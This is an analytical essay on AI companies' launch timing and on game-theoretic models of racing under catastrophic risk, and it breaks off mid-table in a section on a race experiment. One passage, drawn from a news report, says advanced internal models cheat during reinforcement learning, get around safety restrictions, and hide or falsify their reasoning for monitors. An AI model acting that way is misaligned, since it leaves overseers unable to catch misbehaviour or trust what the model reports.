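On February 5, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both companies had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, but Anthropic moved its announcement forward by 15 minutes. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours of each other. Each company may be timing its launches to spoil the other's, but the close timing doesn't prove it.

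But companies that launch this often will sometimes choose the same day by chance. Amar Ujala counts 14 models from OpenAI and 12 from Anthropic in the 322 days to November 18. If each company chose its dates independently, the expected number of same-day pairs would be about 0.5 (14 × 12 ÷ 322). There were at least three, counting Opus 5.5 once with each of the two OpenAI models launched the same day.

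That comparison exaggerates the surprise, because launching Sol and Luna together was one decision. Amar Ujala names all 14 OpenAI models, and they came out on about 10 dates if the three versions of GPT-5.6 appeared together in July. The newspaper doesn't list Anthropic's models, but its total fits the year's public launches, leaving out the restricted Mythos versions. Those launches were Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5; and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's pages confirm some of the dates. For example, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) gives June 30 for Sonnet 5, and *Announcements* gives November 9 for Fable 5.2.

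With 10 OpenAI dates and 12 Anthropic dates, there were at least two shared days. How unlikely that is depends on which days the companies would consider:

| Possible launch days | Expected shared days | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| All 322 days | 0.37 | about 5% |
| 230 weekdays | 0.52 | about 10% |
| 138 Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays | 0.87 | about 22% |

The fairest assumption is that launches can fall on any weekday, since companies rarely launch at weekends. The last row is too restrictive because Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on a Monday. A 10 percent chance is not low enough to rule out coincidence, especially as people did the calculation only after noticing these shared days and could have noticed others. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had independently chosen weekdays for all 44 models that Amar Ujala counts, about three pairs of models from different companies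 would be expected to share a launch date.

Launches a day or two apart are even less surprising. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3. With 10 and 12 launch dates, nearly two pairs would be expected to fall within two days of each other by chance, even if weekends count as possible launch days. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report, says OpenAI had temporarily delayed Astra to strengthen security and monitoring. Fable 5.1 may have affected the choice of day, but it can hardly explain why Astra was ready that week.

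Even if the shared launch day was not a coincidence, one company was not necessarily responding to the other. In *What AI slowdown?*, Forlini and Nolan (2026) describe the September 22 launches as part of a price war. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cost about 40 percent less to run than Opus 5, and OpenAI cut its prices to half the promotional rate for GPT-5.6. Businesses were watching their spending more closely, and both companies faced competition from cheaper open-weight models, so both had the same reason to offer something less expensive that month. OpenAI also often releases cheaper versions after a flagship model.

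The test misses slower responses. GPT-5.2 would not count as a response to Gemini 3, because GPT-5.2 came 23 days later. Widening the window doesn't solve the problem, though. There were 44 launches in 322 days, about one a week, so almost any launch would follow a rival's closely enough to count as a response.

### October and November 2026

PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* describes OpenAI as having "answered" Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by halving the price of its mid-tier model, GPT-6.1 Terra. By the article's own dates, OpenAI launched Terra on October 26, and Google announced Carbon on October 28. OpenAI might have heard about Carbon in advance, but PYMNTS offers no evidence that it did.

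Google had launched its previous flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, only two weeks earlier, in the same week that Meta launched Muse Wonder, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*. Replacing its best model so soon looks like a reaction to a rival, but in Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, says that the company's researchers and models were working together to advance capabilities faster. Google had reason to present the pace as its own achievement, but a developer whose tools improve would launch more often even without rivals.

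In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all launched flagships within nine days:

| Date | Launch | Other possible reasons for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| November 9 | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | Anthropic began presenting its share offering to investors on November 10 |
| November 9 or 10 | Wider release of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Google had promised this in October |
| November 17 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 |

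The sources disagree slightly about the date of Carbon's wider release. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* puts it later on the same day as Fable 5.2, while TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) puts it on November 10. Google then launched two smaller models, Hydrogen on November 12 and Neon on November 18.

The reasons in the table are only possibilities. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* notes that Anthropic's launch was close to its share sale but doesn't claim that the sale determined the date. If the sale did determine the date, the launch was partly aimed at investors who were comparing Anthropic with its rivals, so competition would still have influenced the timing.

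The strongest sign of a response in November is the price of GPT-6.2 Astra. On November 9, Anthropic cut the price of its best model from $10 to $8 for a million tokens of input and from $50 to $40 for a million tokens of output. Eight days later, OpenAI made the same cuts to the price of its own. That is enough time to change a price, though not to build a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also compares Astra with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work and puts Astra 5.5 points ahead at 5 percent of the cost, so OpenAI must have considered its rival's launch when presenting the model. Neither the price cuts nor the comparison shows whether OpenAI would have launched on November 17 anyway.

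### How long a lead lasts

Launching early makes the most sense if the company stays ahead for a while. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. Some of these changes may not reflect real differences, because the scores are uncertain and the margins were often small.

Carbon's lead on another ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, was even shorter. Google announced the model on October 28 with a score of 59, one point ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. PYMNTS reports that Fable 5.2 overtook it on November 9 with 65. Google offered Carbon only to selected cybersecurity specialists during those 12 days, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026), so the model had lost its lead by the time ordinary customers could buy it.

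A company can also launch a model that doesn't take the lead. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, behind Fable 5.2, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The cheaper Sol scored 57, about the same as the flagship OpenAI launched in September, but cost $1.01 per test task instead of $6.24. Many businesses would find that saving more useful than a few extra points.

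Customers switch models nearly as quickly as the rankings change. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026) reports that use of a typical model on Vercel, a developer platform, peaks within four weeks of launch and has a half-life of about six weeks. Opus 5.5 drew the most spending of any model there in October, its first full month, but that was only a little over 14 percent of the total.

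With lives this short, a delay could be costly or almost harmless, depending on why customers leave. Suppose a model's sales halve every six weeks because rivals keep improving. A company that launches two weeks late loses about 21 percent of the model's lifetime sales. With a half-life of six months, it would lose only about 5 percent. But if customers leave because they like to try whatever is newest, the decline starts at launch, whenever that is, and a delay merely postpones the same sales. Vercel's figures fit either explanation. A manager who believes that rivals' progress makes a model obsolete will worry about every week of delay, even though the lead won't last.

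Short leads weaken the case for launching first to keep customers. In the earlier example with identical products, the companies have no reason to race unless the first mover keeps more than about 64 percent of the market. Keeping that much seems unlikely on Vercel but more plausible when customers are large companies tied to one provider's software.

Choi and colleagues give other reasons to expect a lasting advantage. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, and an assistant that has learned a person's habits is harder to replace. Both benefits require a launch. Choi and colleagues also point out that a developer can use a better model to build the next one faster. This may be the most valuable advantage, but a developer can get it without launching the model, so it is a reason to develop quickly and not necessarily to deploy early.

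## How beliefs about rivals set the pace

A company can gain from developing quickly without launching anything, but how much it gains depends on whether its rivals are hurrying too. It usually must guess, because it has to choose its own pace before it can find out. Economists have worked out how such guesses affect a race in which speed brings a risk of disaster for everyone in it.

### An expectation that makes itself true

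In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that each decide when to stop developing a dangerous technology. A firm's profit grows as its own technology improves and shrinks as its rival's improves. In the simplest version, the risk of disaster is constant while either firm is developing, and a disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Once both stop, the risk disappears, and they keep earning money from what they already built.

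Four annual rates determine what each choice is worth. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real companies:

- The discount rate is 0.05, so profit a year from now counts for about 5 percent less than profit today.
- The disaster hazard is 0.12 while anyone is developing, or about an 11 percent chance of disaster each year.
- The firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.10.
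- Its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 0.06.

For a firm that now earns 1 a year, the value of all its future profits is:

value = 1 ÷ (discount rate + disaster hazard − gain from own progress + loss from rival's progress)

The hazard works like extra discounting because it makes later profits less likely. Any rate that does not apply drops out of the formula.

| What the two firms do | Calculation | Value to the firm |
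|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 1 ÷ 0.05 | 20 |
| The firm races and its rival stops | 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.12 − 0.10) = 1 ÷ 0.07 | 14.3 |
| Both race | 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.12 − 0.10 + 0.06) = 1 ÷ 0.13 | 7.7 |
| The firm stops and its rival races | 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.12 + 0.06) = 1 ÷ 0.23 | 4.3 |

A firm does better by matching its rival, whether the rival stops or races. Suppose the firms choose once, at the same time. Compared with racing, stopping gains a firm 5.7 if its rival also stops and loses it 3.3 if its rival races. The firm should therefore stop only if it thinks its rival is more than about 37 percent likely to stop, which is 3.3 ÷ (5.7 + 3.3).

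If both firms put that chance at 30 percent, racing is worth 9.7 to each and stopping 9.0, so both race and conclude that they were right to be pessimistic. If both put it at 45 percent, stopping is worth 11.4 and racing 10.7, so both stop, and their optimism looks just as well founded. Only the expectations differ between the two cases, as in a race driven by fear of missing out. A false rumor that lowers both estimates from 45 to 30 percent is enough to start a race that neither firm wants.

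The more dangerous the technology, the less assurance a firm needs that its rival will stop. At a hazard of 0.20, a firm should stop if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that its rival will. At a hazard of 0.11, that chance must exceed 53 percent. Below 0.10, the firm races whatever it expects its rival to do.

### If each firm could see the other stop

The 37 percent threshold applies when a firm cannot count on its rival to see what it does and respond. In the full model, firms can stop at any time but cannot start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, the firm that stops first knows that its rival will then prefer 20 to 14.3 and stop too. With the numbers above, both firms stop immediately in every equilibrium.

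Perfect information does not always stop a race so early. If the hazard starts at 0.02 and grows fivefold over eight years, both firms keep developing until it reaches 0.10, the rate at which their own progress raises their profits. In this example, a firm with no active rival would stop at the same point, so rivalry does not push the technology any further.

Rivalry can push development further when progress also takes market share from the other firm. Fudenberg and Koh show that the technology then goes at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started, and at most as far as a firm would take it if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. A firm with that mistaken belief overestimates the profit from continuing because it expects to pull ahead of a rival that in fact keeps up. In one of their examples, the two limits are 1.9 and 3.5 units of development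 time, so competition could carry the technology almost twice as far.

### Learning late that a rival has stopped

Real companies may not learn for some time that a rival has stopped developing. During the delay, the firm that stopped makes no progress while the other keeps improving, and the risk of disaster continues.

With the same illustrative rates, stopping first is worth 17.1 if the news takes a year on average to reach the rival, 12.5 if it takes four years, and 7.7 if it takes 16 years, which is the same as racing forever. If the news takes longer than that, two firms that expect each other to race will never stop, and a disaster is certain to happen eventually. They could still stop if each expected the other to stop.

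The sixteen-year limit is far longer than an AI company could plausibly hide that it had stopped, but the limit depends on how patient the firms are. If they discounted future profits at 20 percent a year instead of 5, the limit would be four years.

Faster news creates a smaller problem, in that each firm would like the other to stop first. With a one-year delay, a firm that keeps racing until it learns that its rival has stopped gets 19.6, while the firm that stopped first gets 17.1. Both may therefore hold out, although each loses about 1.6 for every year they both continue. With a three-month delay the payoffs are 19.9 and 19.1, so a firm gains little by holding out. Fudenberg and Koh prove, under some further conditions, that once detection is fast enough, firms race past the point where they would have stopped under perfect information by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion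 to the delay.

### When the rival might never stop

All of this assumes that each firm knows the other would stop under the right circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. This might be a company whose managers think the danger is imaginary. In this version, trust is the probability a firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop.

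Two firms can coordinate by stopping together on a date they both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows once it finds out. Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, but it also makes it more tempting to break an agreement to stop together. A firm can keep racing past the agreed date and stop only once it has proof that its rival has stopped. The sooner that proof would arrive, the less the firm loses by waiting for it. If both firms reason this way, neither stops, because each is waiting for the other.

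The table shows what each choice is worth to a firm that believes there is a 55 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The other rates are unchanged.

| Average time to detect a stop | Agreement: stop on the date | Agreement: race until there is proof | No agreement: stop first | No agreement: race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 13.0 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| 10 years | 13.0 | 13.2 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
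| 5 years | 13.0 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |

A willing rival is assumed to stop on the agreed date in the "agreement" columns and, in the "no agreement" columns, to stop only after learning that the firm has stopped.

When detection takes 15 years, a firm does slightly better by keeping the agreement, so stopping together can be an equilibrium. When it takes 10 years, a firm would rather wait for proof, so the agreement fails. Stopping first is still too risky, so in every equilibrium both firms race until disaster strikes. When detection takes five years, stopping first is worth the risk even without an agreement. Better monitoring that cuts detection time from 15 years to 10 therefore makes the outcome worse, but cutting it to five makes the outcome better than it was at 15.

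With these numbers, faster detection does this harm only when trust is between about 52 and 62 percent and detection takes many years. The danger is much greater in the paper's own example, where disaster would come after an average of one unit of time. If that unit is a year, the harmful range of detection delays at 8 percent trust runs from about 28 months down to about seven. Those delays are more realistic for detecting that a company has stopped developing. A weak monitoring scheme could therefore be worse than none, although this depends on numbers that nobody knows for AI.

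Monitoring also can't fully replace trust. In the illustrative case, if each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop below about 21 percent, both race in every equilibrium, even if they can observe each other instantly. If each firm puts that chance at 55 percent and observes its rival with a three-month delay, the chance that two firms willing to stop will race forever is at most about 6 percent.

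### Staying level with safety research

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let firms pause and resume development freely. They also add a safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above it.

Two firms that start level with the threshold can race, which means developing at top speed, or pace, which means advancing only as fast as the threshold does. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit at top speed, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant annual hazard that would make a race worth as much to the firms as the actual, possibly rising, risk does:

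- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestricted racing is not.

These conditions apply when firms base their choices only on their current capabilities and the safety threshold, not on how they reached that position.

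The lower limit is the extra growth in profit that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the danger is smaller than that, both firms earn more by racing, so they are not trapped in a race they would like to end. The public might be trapped in such a race, because the firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster.

The upper limit is the extra growth that a single firm gets from its own speed. Above that limit, a leading firm gains by slowing to the safe pace for a while, even if its rival never slows down, because the leader's technology determines the danger until the rival catches up.

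Suppose α is 0.10, β is 0.06 and the discount rate is 0.05, as before, and the safety threshold rises at half of top speed. The limits are then 0.02 and 0.05:

| Constant hazard above the threshold | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 33.3 | Racing |
| 0.03 | 25 | 33.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 14.3 | 33.3 | Pacing |

In the middle row, expectations decide the outcome, as they did in *Racing to Ruin*. Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm with a small lead that slows to the safe pace until its rival catches up. Whether slowing is worthwhile depends entirely on what the rival does next. If the rival keeps to that pace too, the slowdown leads to lasting safety. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has to race again and earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have earned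 by racing throughout.

Firms in this model can resume development, so each can promise to pace as long as the other does and threaten to race forever if the other speeds up. This threat is credible when the hazard never rises above the upper limit, because racing is then a firm's best response to a rival that races. A firm in *Racing to Ruin* cannot make such a threat after it stops, because stopping is permanent.

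Faster safety research reduces what a firm gives up by pacing. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of top speed instead of 50, the limits would fall to 0.008 and 0.02. A hazard of 0.03 would then rule out unrestricted racing, and pacing would be possible even at a hazard of 0.01.

It also matters when the firms start to pace. If both are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety research catches up, and the danger continues while they wait. With a hazard of 0.03, racing is more profitable for both if the pause would last more than about 6.4 years. If the firms put off an agreement for too long, neither may therefore want it any more.

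### Progress that stays hidden until launch

Pacing is harder to sustain when new capabilities stay hidden until launch, and the same model shows how much difference the delay makes.

Suppose two firms have agreed to develop at half speed, and it takes a year for a new capability to reach the public. One firm secretly develops at full speed. By the time its rival notices, the cheating firm is half a year of full-speed work ahead. The rival can then race at full speed too, but no faster, so the gap never closes. The cheating firm earns about 3 percent more in every later year than it would in an even race.

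The longest lag the agreement can survive depends on the hazard. With the rates used above, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 12 years if the hazard is 0.03, but only about 2.2 years if it is 0.022, just above the lower limit. Pacing can survive any lag if the hazard is above 0.05, and it fails even with a very short lag if the hazard is below 0.02. Hidden progress therefore matters most when pacing is only slightly more profitable than racing.

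A company can shorten the lag without launching earlier by showing its internal progress to outsiders. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an evaluator inside the company track its unreleased models. This may be more valuable than their numbers imply, because they assume that an internal model brings no benefit before its launch. A real developer can use such a model to speed up its research, which makes secret progress more tempting.

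### When knowing a rival's position adds risk

The case for openness looks weaker in an older model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winning team's AI works with probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

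For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5. A team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.6, so it wins, but it has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the winner, so cutting safety gains a team little.

How much risk a team accepts also depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table applies their formulas to three cases and gives the probability of disaster:

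| Teams, enmity and μ | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.2, μ = 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 35% |

In the top row, more information means more risk. Teams that know nothing about their capabilities all choose the same safety level, and with two teams the best choice is to take every precaution. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team can see exactly how close its nearest competitor is. With an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level equal to its lead. If the lead is 0.3, it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster, because more caution would risk letting a competitor overtake it. It takes full precautions only if it leads by at least 1.

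The bottom row is an exception. When capability matters little and teams do not much mind losing, it is safer for everyone to know every team's capability than for each team to know only its own. A team that knows only that its own capability is low assumes it must take risks to win, whereas one that can see it has a modest lead can be careful, because its rival has little reason to take great risks to overtake it.

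The safest column describes a kind of ignorance that AI companies hardly have today. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that researchers were close to it, because they knew their resources but not how hard it would be to build powerful AI. Companies now compare their models on public rankings every few weeks, so they know much more about where they stand.

### Where a rival is and what it is doing

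Information about rivals can either calm a race or make it more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how capable the others are, but they choose their safety levels only once, so no team can slow down in response to another's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that a rival has stopped and can respond by stopping too. A company that knows how capable a rival is can judge how much it might gain by cutting corners, whereas one that knows the rival has stopped has less reason to fear that holding back will leave it behind.

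Other work also suggests that knowing where competitors stand in the race can be harmful. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that choose whether to support a moratorium on superintelligence. In the model, a moratorium is stable in more cases when the countries' relative capabilities are more uncertain. Exploratory results in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* link players' choices to their position in the race.

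However, the two kinds of information are hard to separate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms detect cheating by watching each other's capabilities, because a rival that has advanced too far must have been developing too fast. Repeated measurements of a rival's capability show its speed as well as its position. Knowing positions is more likely to help when companies have agreed on a pace and can respond if someone exceeds it. Without such an agreement, the same figures mostly show which companies are about to overtake others.

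This suggests that monitors should disclose as little about capability as they can while still proving that a company is holding back. For example, an inspector might confirm that a company has not started a large training run but keep the scores of its internal models private. However, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can interfere with building trust, and *Racing to Ruin* shows that monitoring achieves little where trust is very low.

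### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow the race

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models, greater danger makes restraint easier. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for a race to AGI. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, and assumes that whoever deploys first takes nearly the whole prize.

Suppose AGI is worth 30 to the winner, costs 8 to deploy, and has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is unsafe, each side loses 100 in the resulting catastrophe. Deploying first has an expected value of 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = −4. A side whose rival deploys first gains nothing and faces the same risk, so its expected value is −0.2 × 100 = −20. Each side would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even though it expects a net loss from deploying.

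Making the catastrophe worse does not change this preference. If the loss from it is 200, deploying first is worth −24 and letting the rival go first is worth −40. The advantage of going first is still 16, because the expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both cases. A side therefore deploys first whenever the prize is worth more than 10, regardless of how bad the catastrophe would be. Deployment is profitable only if the prize is worth more than 35 in the milder case and 60 in the worse one, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of prizes for which both sides rush to deploy at an expected loss. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

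The result depends on the assumption that a side faces the same risk whether it waits or deploys. That assumption holds only if the rival is certain to deploy anyway. Tan compares deploying first with letting the rival deploy first, but leaves out the possibility that neither deploys.

Suppose instead that there is some chance the rival would also hold back, and that nothing happens if neither side deploys. The size of the catastrophe then matters again:

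| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Value of deploying first | Value of waiting if the rival deploys | Chance of the rival also holding back at which waiting becomes better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | −20 | 80% |
| 200 | −24 | −40 | 40% |
| 400 | −64 | −80 | 20% |

A side that is certain its rival will deploy ignores the size of the catastrophe, as in Tan's model. But a side that sees even a modest chance of its rival holding back becomes more willing to wait as the potential damage grows, which is consistent with *Racing to Ruin*. Tan similarly argues that in a nuclear standoff, a country that does not attack can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

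Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to keep accelerating. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race starts and can cooperate if the danger is large enough. But a race that has begun may still be able to stop. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* can stop after they have started developing because each expects the other to respond. By the same reasoning, a limited disaster might slow the race, contrary to Tan's prediction, if it persuaded each side that the other had become frightened enough to wait.

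Greater danger can prolong a race in a second way, even when rivals would respond to restraint. At the end of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that stays dangerous after development stops, so stopping prevents only the additional risk from further progress. A firm should stop when the annual increase in the hazard, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the current hazard, exceeds the gain from its own progress. With a gain of 0.10, a discount rate of 0.05 and a hazard that rises by 0.012 a year, a firm stops if the hazard is now 0.05, because 0.012 ÷ (0.05 + 0.05) is 0.12. If the hazard is already 0.15, the result is only 0.06, and the firm continues because it has less expected future to protect.

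Beliefs about a rival's competence can also speed up a race. Tan shows that a side that thinks its own AGI would be safer has an extra reason to go first, and that this reason grows with the size of the catastrophe. In the example, a side believes its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75 percent chance. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the side deploys once the prize is worth more than 3.75, instead of 10. If the loss would be 200, the side deploys even for a prize worth nothing, to keep its rival from going first. Both sides may believe their own system is safer, though at least one of them must be wrong.

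In Tan's model, monitoring helps when it shows that the rival is still far from AGI, because the leader then knows it has time to be careful. When it shows that the rival is about to succeed, the side that is behind may rush to deploy an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. If the side that came second received 30 percent, the prize would have to be worth 25, instead of 10, before either side rushed to deploy. Companies whose customers switch easily already share the market to some extent without an agreement, so the winner-take-all assumption fits them less well than it might fit two states competing for military dominance.

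## What rivals can see of each other, and how they respond

Firms in economic models usually know exactly what kind of information they have about each other. But managers of AI companies have to piece together a rival's position from its products, its public documents and gossip, and they learn much more about what it has launched than about what it is working on.

### What shows and what stays hidden

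| What a company can observe | What it can learn | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Launched products | The model's abilities, price and speed | How long ago the rival finished the model |
| Research papers | Methods that the rival chose to publish | Methods that it kept secret |
| Benchmark results | The rival's approximate position | Results that the rival left out |
| Job advertisements and departures | Which kinds of work are growing | Whether the work is succeeding |
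| Data centers | Roughly how much computing power the rival has | What the computers are doing |
| Leaks and rumors | Sometimes an internal result or a launch date | Whether the information is true |

The facts that matter most in a race are mainly internal to the rival, such as how good its unreleased models are, how its current training runs are going, and when it plans to launch. Companies may therefore act on very poor information. In September 2026, for example, a false rumor about the Millennium Prize Problems was enough to make OpenAI put its best model to work on them.

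Suppose every company's internal models improve by one point a month on some index, and companies launch a model two to six months after finishing it. When a rival launches a model that scores 150, its best internal model scores between 152 and 156. A company whose internal model scores 154 could be anywhere from two points ahead to two points behind. Its managers will think they lead by four points if they compare their internal model with the rival's product, or trail by two if they assume the worst. If two equally advanced companies both assume the worst, each will believe it is behind.

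### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

The most detailed outside evidence on internal models comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's data and interviewed employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR studied three recent unreleased models. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. The July model was more than three months old and still unreleased when METR published its findings on November 5. Four days later, Anthropic launched Fable 5.2, which may be a version of one of the three. Anthropic may never have meant to sell the others, since developers also train models purely for research.

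Including unreleased models raises the estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving. METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 when it released its small model Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Over a year, the difference is a little over two months of progress at the old pace. That is well within METR's margin of error, so it is weak evidence that outsiders misjudge the speed by much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi sees a larger difference. He writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Mythos was a single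 jump and the underlying rate had not changed, but that the internal models rule this out.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a "roadmap" for going faster. His argument is reasonable, because evidence of how fast Anthropic is moving could also help rivals catch up, but it also serves Anthropic's interest in keeping its methods secret.

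Anthropic's risk report shows how much a public summary can leave out. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was accurate, but a rival reading it might have imagined a much lower number. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but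 thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

OpenAI disclosed more about its training on November 22, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on the company's pretraining progress in an essay calling for common limits across the industry. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes Altman as hoping that this transparency would help developers agree on such limits. Rivals still have to trust that OpenAI chose representative figures.

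A better internal model does not necessarily give a company an equally large advantage in its daily work. Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI, in which the length of research task that its systems could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied. A company that judges a rival's internal progress from benchmark trends may therefore overestimate it.

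### Employees who think the models are unsafe to release

The news site Axios interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on November 24. Mills writes that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than those they sell, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and whether to train new ones at all. Some think researchers can solve the safety problems, while others want training to stop.

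According to Mills, more capable models get better during reinforcement learning at earning rewards by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. Researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehavior, but the sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

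The sources are anonymous, and the report does not establish how common their view is. Anthropic alone has thousands of employees, so two dozen people could be a small minority. "Far more powerful" is their description, without test scores to support it. But neither company denied having such models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

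A competitor's managers could draw opposite conclusions from this report. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their best models off the market, those models will not take away customers soon, so the competitor has less reason to rush a launch. But researchers at both companies may be using the same models to build better ones, which gives the competitor a reason to speed up development.

### An experiment with a rival in view

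It is hard to observe how companies respond to each other's risks, because they rarely explain their decisions and never face the same situation twice. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead paid volunteers to play a simulated AI race.

They matched participants online in pairs, with each person playing a company that was developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The choices also earned points:

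| Player's choice | Points if the opponent plays Safe | Points if the opponent plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
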